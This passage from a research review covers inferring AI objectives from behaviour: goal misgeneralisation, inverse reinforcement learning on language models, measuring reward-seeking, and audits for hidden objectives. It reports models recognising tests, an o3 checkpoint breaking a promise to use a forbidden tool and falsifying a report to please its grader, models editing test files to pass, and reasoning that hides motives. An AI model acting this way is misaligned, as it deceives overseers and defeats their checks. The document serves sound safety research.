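The success rate alone would not have revealed this, because it could look like the result of a fairly good attempt to get the coin. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that the agent got the coin in 59% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5% because the coin is often on the way. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive.

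More varied training largely solved the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reported another replication, in which varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere.

An agent can also learn a proxy that is less closely tied to the reward than the one in CoinRun. In another game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting them was a good strategy. When keys were plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless.

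### When exceptions are rare

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) examines why training sometimes fails to correct such a goal even when it contains some exceptions. Suppose an agent scores 1 for getting the coin and 0 otherwise, and the coin is away from the end in 1% of training levels. An agent that always runs to the end and misses those coins averages 0.99. If training stops within 0.01 of the best possible score, it may stop with this agent. In a new set of levels where the coin is away from the end 90% of the time, the same agent would average 0.1.

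Their first theorem generalises this argument. It shows that standard training can leave the wrong goal in place, but not how often this happens. The CoinRun results suggest that real training can respond to quite rare exceptions.

Their remedy is to train on the levels where the agent has the most regret, here the gap between its score and the best possible score on that level. For the agent that always runs right, those are the levels where the coin has moved, and its regret there is 1. An agent that always gets the coin has no regret on any level, so the minimum worst-case regret is 0. If training brings the worst-case regret to within 0.01 of that minimum, the agent can lose at most 0.01 on average, whichever of these levels it meets later. In experiments with simple mazes, existing regret-based methods led to less goal misgeneralisation than standard training, though they did not always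 prevent it.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the developers can generate levels that separate the two goals and reward the agent correctly on them. If no available level separates them, an agent that runs right is optimal and no amount of training will change it. This corresponds to structural non-identifiability, with the training process in place of the observer. The case with 1% exceptions is closer to practical non-identifiability, because the information is available but training isn't precise enough to use it.

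### What the agent learned earlier

If the reward is consistent with several goals, something else has to determine which one the agent acquires. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict this goal from the agent's training history. They trained 298 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in a maze. Many of the agents then trained in a second stage with a different object. Afterwards, each agent faced 276 pairs of objects, 100 times per pair, and could go to either object.

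The training did not require the agents' preferences between these objects to be consistent, but they mostly were. Brown and Young gave each object a score and assumed that an agent chooses between two objects by the softmax rule. For the 108 agents trained without distracting objects, scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 90% of the remaining pairs.

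Preferences from the first stage often survived the second. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training adds to the values of the goal object's features until the object reaches a fixed value. Suppose, as a simplification, that this fixed value is 4 and all features gain value equally fast. Training on a red cross gives 2 to red and 2 to cross. If the next goal is a black cross, its shape already gives it a value of 2, so black and cross gain only 1 each.

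| Training | Value of red | Value of black | Value of cross | Probability of choosing a red ring over a black ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black cross only | 0 | 2 | 2 | 12% |
| Red cross, then black cross | 2 | 1 | 3 | 73% |
| Black cross, then red cross | 1 | 2 | 3 | 27% |

The agents in the first two rows finished their training on the same reward and value the black cross equally, but they have opposite preferences between the rings. An observer who knew only the final reward could not predict this difference.

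The full model also lets some features gain value faster than others and lets training on one feature affect another. With 57 parameters shared by all 298 agents, it predicted their choices better than the alternatives Brown and Young tried. When fitted only to agents with one stage of training, it also predicted the choices of agents with two. However, a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order probably matters less than the table suggests.

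These results come from one type of network in simple mazes and may not carry over to other agents. Brown and Young's agents generally relied more on shape than on colour. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time, matching the colour rather than the shape.

### Which ambiguities are old and which are new

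The training reward cannot be identified from the behaviour of even a perfectly trained agent, because rescaling the reward or applying potential shaping to it leaves the best policy unchanged. This ambiguity matters less for trained agents than for people, because developers can look up the reward.

The ambiguity between preferences and mistakes also applies to the objective the agent pursues. The agent ran past the coin when it was moved, which showed that it was not competently seeking it. It may have had a different goal, or it may have wanted the coin but failed to recognise it in an unfamiliar place and expected to find it further right. Choosing between these explanations requires an assumption about the planner, just as it does for a person.

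Langosco and colleagues' formal definition of goal misgeneralisation includes such an assumption. It compares the probability of the agent's path if the agent is pursuing some goal with the probability of that path if the agent is following a fixed set of responses. In a small grid, this comparison correctly classified an agent that headed for the wrong square as pursuing a goal, and an agent that got stuck when its starting point changed as not pursuing one. But the calculation needs a prior over possible goals and a model of how goals produce actions. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior is hard to define and that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

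Agents that learn raise a new difficulty, because the training reward can be known exactly and still not determine the agent's objective. An observer of a person has too little information to work out what the person wants, but in CoinRun the training itself did not distinguish getting the coin from going right. Which objective the network learned depended on which was easier for it to learn, and reading the developers' code would not have helped an observer predict which one it would learn.

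Developers have better ways to find out what an agent is pursuing than observers of people do. They can vary the environment, as in the work on identification from several environments, and they can retrain the agent with a different history to see what changes. But they have to think of the right test. For instance, an agent that aims to go right and one that aims for the wall at the end of the level behave the same even after the coin has moved.

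To separate those two, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right. They also examined the critic, a part of the network that estimates future reward and guides the training of the part that chooses actions. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and the coin had no detectable effect on them. An observer who looked inside the agent and treated the critic's estimates as its preferences would have expected it to stop at the wall.

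## What actions reveal about the objectives of language models

The CoinRun agent could not tell that researchers had moved the coin to test it, but a large language model can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently as a result. Observers have far more evidence about language models than about traders, but some of it may only show how a model behaves when it is being tested.

### More evidence than a market gives

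A developer can put a model in the same situation 300 times, with no memory of earlier attempts, and count how often it makes each choice. The same test isn't possible with a trader, who remembers yesterday's prices and never faces quite the same market twice. The developer can also choose the situation, and can save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, to see when a behaviour first appeared.

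The survey *AI Deception* (2025) lists three ways to look for a hidden objective. Auditors can search the training data for the origins of suspicious behaviour, try to draw the objective out through conversation, or examine the model's weights and its activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text). An economist with an order book has no equivalent of the training data, weights or activations.

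Researchers can change a language model's beliefs, whereas economists usually have to make assumptions about what people believe. For example, researchers can train two copies of a model on invented documents that give the copies opposite beliefs, then compare what they do.

Behaviour is easiest to interpret if the model has one stable objective, but it may not have one. Suppose a model sides with users in 90% of conversations but only 10% of coding tasks. An observer who pools equal numbers of both finds that it sides with users half the time. The softmax rule then gives a reward difference of zero, which suggests indifference even though the model has a strong tendency in each setting. For this reason, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) treats a model's tendency to please its grader, the automated process that scores its answers,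 as specific to a range of tasks.

### Tests that a model may recognise

In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) writes a model's policy as π(a | h, z), where a is the action, h is the conversation so far and z is any signal correlated with being tested, such as an artificial-sounding prompt. If the policy can depend on z, a model that always behaves well and a model that behaves well only when z suggests a test can produce the same results in every test. Passing therefore shows only that the model has one of the policies that behave well under these tests. The failure to identify which one is structural, because more tests of the same kind would not help.

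To show that such a model can exist, Santos-Grueiro further trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model. The resulting model complied perfectly when the prompt explicitly signalled a test, but its behaviour diverged when the prompt only implied one. Because the training was designed to produce this result, the experiment does not show how often ordinary training produces it.

How much the theorem matters in practice depends on how reliably a model distinguishes tests from real use. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever it classifies an input as real use, and it misclassifies 5% of tests. If those errors are independent, 100 tests will expose the misbehaviour with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, which is more than 99%. The failure to identify its objective is then only a practical one. Repeating one test 100 times is less effective, because the model may classify it correctly every time.

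Some models recognise when they are being tested. In one of the transcripts that Højmark and colleagues selected as illustrations, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. An observer who saw only the choice would have counted it as evidence that the model put users first.

### Inferring a reward from a model's text

Inverse reinforcement learning can be applied to text much as it is to trades. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text. A classifier supplied the reward, so they knew the true reward function. They then paired non-toxic text from the trained model with toxic text from the original model, and looked for a function that scored the non-toxic text higher by a clear margin. This function was a weighted sum of the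 numbers the model uses to represent a text internally.

The inferred functions labelled new sentences as toxic or non-toxic with an accuracy of 84% for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one, both slightly better than the true reward function. This makes them useful classifiers, but it also shows that they are not exact copies of the true function. Their accuracy measures how well they detect toxicity, not how closely they match the reward that shaped the model. The researchers also chose the pairs by toxicity, so they already knew what the reward was about, which an auditor looking for an unknown objective would not know.

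Fitting produced 60 reward functions for the smaller model, one after each pass through the data. Eight performed about equally well but scored the same kinds of text differently, some mainly penalising toxic text and others mainly rewarding non-toxic text. Joselowitz and colleagues regard this ambiguity as a strength, because the alternatives may reflect different human preferences. But one known classifier had shaped the model's behaviour, and the eight functions came from different stages of one fitting procedure, so nothing in the data links their differences to differences between people.

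*IR³* (2026) compares the trained model with the original more directly. It assumes that training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor proportional to exp(R/β), where R is the reward and β is a constant. Rearranging gives

R(x, y) = β·log(π₁(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + c(x),

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π₀ the original policy and π₁ the trained one. If training doubles the probability of one answer and halves that of another, the first answer's reward is higher by β·ln 4, or about 1.4β. The term c(x) cancels when an observer compares two answers to the same prompt, so behaviour cannot determine it. One number is therefore missing for each prompt, just as one was missing for each state in the economists' models. The formula also assumes that training ran to its best possible result. If it stopped early, the formula gives a reward that would explain the model's behaviour, which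 may not be the reward that the developers used.

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, set out to measure the ambiguity. They model the preference for one text over another with the same rule as the two-option agent,

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−α·θᵀΔφ)),

where Δφ lists the differences between the texts' features, θ lists the weight of each feature in the reward, and α is the sensitivity, which they fix. They start from a broad prior over θ and update it through five rounds of data. A wide posterior means that many rewards fit.

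Bou and colleagues compared one round of inference with five in a model with a billion parameters. The logarithm of their measure of the posterior's volume fell from −196 to −897, while accuracy on pairs of texts hardly changed (from 76.0% to 75.2%). They conclude that the extra rounds reduce ambiguity rather than improve the fit.

The fall in uncertainty may overstate how much can be learned from the data, because the approximate posterior treats the weights as independent. If two features always rise and fall together, the data can determine only the sum of their weights. If each weight starts with a standard deviation of 1, its exact posterior standard deviation can never fall below about 0.7, because one weight can still rise as the other falls. The approximation ignores this trade-off, so it might give a standard deviation of 0.1 with a moderate amount of data and approach zero with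 more, making each weight look precisely estimated when only the sum is.

A better test of an inferred reward is to train a model with it. Bou and colleagues retrained the original model with the reward from each round. With the first round's reward, the model learned to avoid toxic words by writing meaningless fragments such as "Edit. And". With the rewards from later rounds, it wrote coherent text, and toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward. This supports using the later rewards to reduce toxicity. The first round's result shows that a reward inferred from existing text can work badly once a model starts to maximise it.

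### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI address the narrower question of whether a model does what its developers intend or what its grader rewards. The two usually coincide, because graders usually reward the intended behaviour. Varying the coin's position helped in CoinRun, but more varied training may not help here, because a model that correctly predicts what its grader will reward will get full reward on every new task.

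To separate the two explanations, the researchers gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs about what OpenAI's grader and OpenAI's leadership prefer. They trained one copy on roughly 9,200 documents they had generated, including style guides and news articles, in which the grader prefers one way of writing code and the leadership prefers the alternative. They trained the other copy on about as many documents with the preferences swapped. The documents describe what each party wants but never show a model complying, so the copies have no behaviour to imitate. Stating the preferences in a prompt would be much easier, but the model might disbelieve them or suspect a test.

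A test can show which party a model aims to please only if the parties' preferences conflict. In early trials, the documents described only one party's wishes, and the models changed their code by about the same amount whichever party it was. One model that had learned to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain style, and it reasoned that the leadership must endorse EU law.

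A simple model shows what the contrast achieves. Suppose the log-odds that a copy uses a certain style are

k + g·G + d·D,

where k is the model's own taste and g and d are the weights it gives to the grader and the developer. G is 1 if the grader prefers the style and −1 if it prefers the alternative, and D does the same for the developer. The log-odds are k + g − d for the first copy and k − g + d for the second, so the gap between them is 2(g − d). The model's own taste cancels out. But only the difference between the two weights can be recovered, and a gap of zero fits a model that ignores both parties as well as one that gives them equal weight.

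Højmark and colleagues first ran what amounts to a parameter recovery test. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please users, the grader and the leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, each version favoured the party it had learned to please in every comparison. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. They attribute this to that version's training, which was the least successful of the three and had to overcome the original model's lean towards the grader. This explanation is plausible, but it implies that the method can fail to detect a weakly learned objective.

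They then examined four checkpoints from a training run for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run used reinforcement learning to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They made 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for every combination of three features of coding style, six pairs of parties and two directions of preference. The parties included fictional EU laws as a control. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints, whichever party the grader was paired with. Gaps between the other parties changed little, so the later checkpoints had not simply become better at absorbing documents. The growth was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others.

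Another experiment tested the model's honesty by requiring it to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool and then choose between keeping its promise and completing the task.

| Checkpoint | Promises broken when the grader rewards completion and the leadership wants honesty | Promises broken when the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants completion | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
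| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

*Each percentage comes from about 300 attempts. The last column is calculated from the percentages.*

In both conditions, the late checkpoint mostly did what it had learned the grader rewards, against the supposed wishes of OpenAI's leadership. The early checkpoint broke fewer promises than before in both conditions, so both sets of documents may also have made honesty more prominent in general. If that effect is equal in both copies, it cancels out of the gap, as k does. The researchers found the same pattern in a second task, where the model could falsify a regulatory report.

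For an independent check, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied versions of two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, that had learned to pass coding tests by editing the test files. The average shift towards the grader's preference on one feature of style was 86 percentage points for the gpt-oss-120b version, compared with 33 for the unmodified model, and 15 for the Kimi K2.5 version, compared with 2.

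### Explanations that the contrast cannot separate

Together these experiments are strong evidence that some models respond to what they believe the grader rewards, but do not show why. A model may value reward for its own sake, or it may please the grader so that the developers do not change some other objective it has. Højmark and colleagues call the first terminal reward-seeking and the second instrumental reward-seeking, and their measure counts both.

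Memory could also account for part of the gap. In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled which quotation marks the grader preferred but not the leadership's preference. Training may have made facts about graders easier to recall, which would widen the gap even if the model gave the grader no more weight than before. Højmark and colleagues considered several other explanations, including longer reasoning and better absorption of the documents, and judged that none adequately explained the increase. Even so, recalling the grader more often may lead a model to exactly the same choices as giving the grader more weight.

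The method compares only the parties the researchers name. Something else, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, could have more influence than any of them. A gap near zero in a new model could mean either that the model is indifferent to its grader or that the documents did not affect it. The researchers had to revise their documents and training recipe extensively before the method worked reliably. All their evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run.

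### Stated reasons as evidence

Many models reason in writing before they act, and this reasoning sometimes reveals their motive. In one attempt at the promise task, the late o3 checkpoint wrote in its reasoning that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure, and then that the grader ran unit tests. It then promised not to use the tool and used it anyway.

A model can also act to satisfy its grader without mentioning the grader in its reasoning. On tasks that Højmark and colleagues designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints discussed the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, the model took such an action without discussing the grader in its reasoning.

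A model's activations can reveal some of what its reasoning omits. Højmark and colleagues cite tests by Anthropic in which a monitor found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, although neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning had mentioned grading. When Anthropic intervened on Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its reward in training fell. This is better evidence than a correlation because it shows that the representation affected the model's behaviour.

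Training can make written reasoning less informative. If a developer penalises a model for writing about a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty either by giving up the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it, and its written reasoning would look the same in both cases. An admission of a bad motive is therefore much stronger evidence than the absence of an admission.

*Spilling the Beans* (2025) proposes training models to report their own objectives. The method needs no access to activations, and a report can identify the objective, whereas a simple detector can only indicate whether there is a bad one. But researchers can check the reports only for models whose objectives they already know. To trust reports from other models, they have to assume that honest reporting carries over.

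### Audits with and without access to internals

Researchers can plant an objective in a model and see whether auditors find it. According to *Spilling the Beans*, Marks and colleagues introduced such audits in 2025. They used an exploitable reward model to train a model to have a hidden objective, then compared how much different techniques helped to diagnose it.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made the comparison on a larger scale. They trained 56 versions of a Llama model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being loyal to a certain country, and not to admit to it. An investigator program built on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each version 16 times with each set of tools. In each run it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

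The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without access to the audited model's internals. It used a second model to write varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text instead of replying as an assistant.

Tools that read or altered activations helped less. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on versions that had learned their behaviour from documents and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. They made little difference on versions that had learned from example conversations. One tool, which pushed activations towards honesty, reduced overall success to 22.3%.

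These results don't show that activations contain little information about hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced relevant evidence that the investigator failed to use or couldn't separate from noise. A more capable investigator might do better with the same tools.

The value of access to a model's internals also depends on what the auditor is looking for. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports audits of medical models with planted biases. Three methods that used the models' internals all helped the auditor uncover racial bias, but one of them, which alters activations, made the auditor worse at uncovering age bias. Without internal access, the auditor did best on models whose reasoning mentioned the bias.

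An auditor succeeds in *AuditBench* by naming a model's behaviour. Discovering that a model flatters users, however, does not show whether it does so to please them or to please a grader. Identifying the incentive would take a further experiment, such as changing the model's beliefs about what the users and the grader each want.

### How far past behaviour limits future behaviour

An observer who knows an agent's objective may still be unable to predict its actions, because the observer is also uncertain about the agent's beliefs. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how much can still be predicted. They assume that the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility according to an internal model of cause and effect, and that this model correctly predicts the results of every action in the environment where the observer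 watched the agent.

In the main example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B so that as many patients as possible recover. In the observed population, 40% of patients have a certain level of blood pressure. All of these patients recover with B, and half with A. The AI then has to treat people who also take a second drug, which brings everyone's blood pressure to that level.

Nothing changes for the 40% of patients who would have had that blood pressure anyway. Among them, B cures more people than A, by a margin equal to 20% of all patients. But nobody has seen how the other 60% respond to either treatment at the new blood pressure, and they may differ from the first group in other ways. The AI may predict that B would cure all of them and A none, or the reverse. It could therefore put B's overall advantage anywhere from 20 − 60 = −40 to 20 + 60 = 80 percentage points, so an observer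 cannot tell which treatment it would choose. If more than two thirds of patients had already had that blood pressure and had responded to the treatments in the same way as the 40%, the known difference would have been large enough to guarantee that the AI would choose B.

Bellot and colleagues also work out what happens when the observer knows less.

| What the observer can assume | Possible advantage of B in the AI's view (percentage points) |
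|---|---|
| The AI's beliefs about the original environment are exactly right | −40 to 80 |
| Those beliefs are close to right | −55 to 88 |
| The beliefs are right, but the AI pursues its own measure of health, which is positive for at least 90% of patients who recover | −64 to 82 |
| The AI knows that blood pressure will be affected, but not how | −100 to 100 |

The third row describes an agent that has learned a proxy for its intended objective. If the proxy is closely linked to the objective, the observer still gets some information, though less than before. The last row is an instance of a general theorem. If the agent knows only that some part of its environment has changed, and not how, its earlier behaviour cannot rule out any decision.

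These are worst-case ranges because they allow every internal model that fits the data, however strange. Observing the agent in other environments can narrow the ranges but never widen them, and knowing something about which factors affect recovery can also narrow them. The problem is harder for most language models, because their objectives are rarely as well defined as a recovery rate.

### Whether prediction is enough

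Someone who deploys a model may reasonably care only about what it will do. For that purpose, an objective has to predict behaviour but doesn't have to be the true one. Bellot and colleagues give the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold makes food scarce. This description helps people anticipate how bears will respond to a changing climate, whatever the bear actually believes. Rawat and Rust cite a similar success in engineering, where researchers use inferred rewards to predict trajectories and guide self-driving vehicles in environments outside the data. Højmark and colleagues' measure of reward-seeking doesn't require a true objective either, because they define reward-seeking by how behaviour changes when beliefs change.

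The argument is stronger for language models than for people. Developers mostly want to predict a model rather than satisfy its preferences, so the reversed preferences that worried Armstrong and Mindermann matter less. If two objectives would lead to the same actions in every situation the model could encounter, developers can use either to predict it.

People who study a model can observe it only in situations that have already arisen or that they can create. The medical AI's two possible sets of beliefs predicted the same results until the patients took a second drug. Bou and colleagues inferred their first reward from real differences between two models' texts, but training with it produced nonsense. Even perfect accuracy on familiar cases would not have ruled out such failures, because the competing explanations differ only on unfamiliar ones.

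Developers can deal with this without identifying a single objective, by asking whether all the objectives that remain plausible lead to the same action in the new situation. Economists do the same when several reward functions fit the same choices. Whether the late o3 checkpoint valued reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, it would be likely to break a promise if it believed that its grader rewarded doing so. The two explanations predict different behaviour when the grader can no longer affect the model. A model that valued the grader's approval for its own sake would then have none to pursue, while one that had used approval to protect another objective could pursue that objective openly. A developer would have to test that case separately, and the model might recognise the test.
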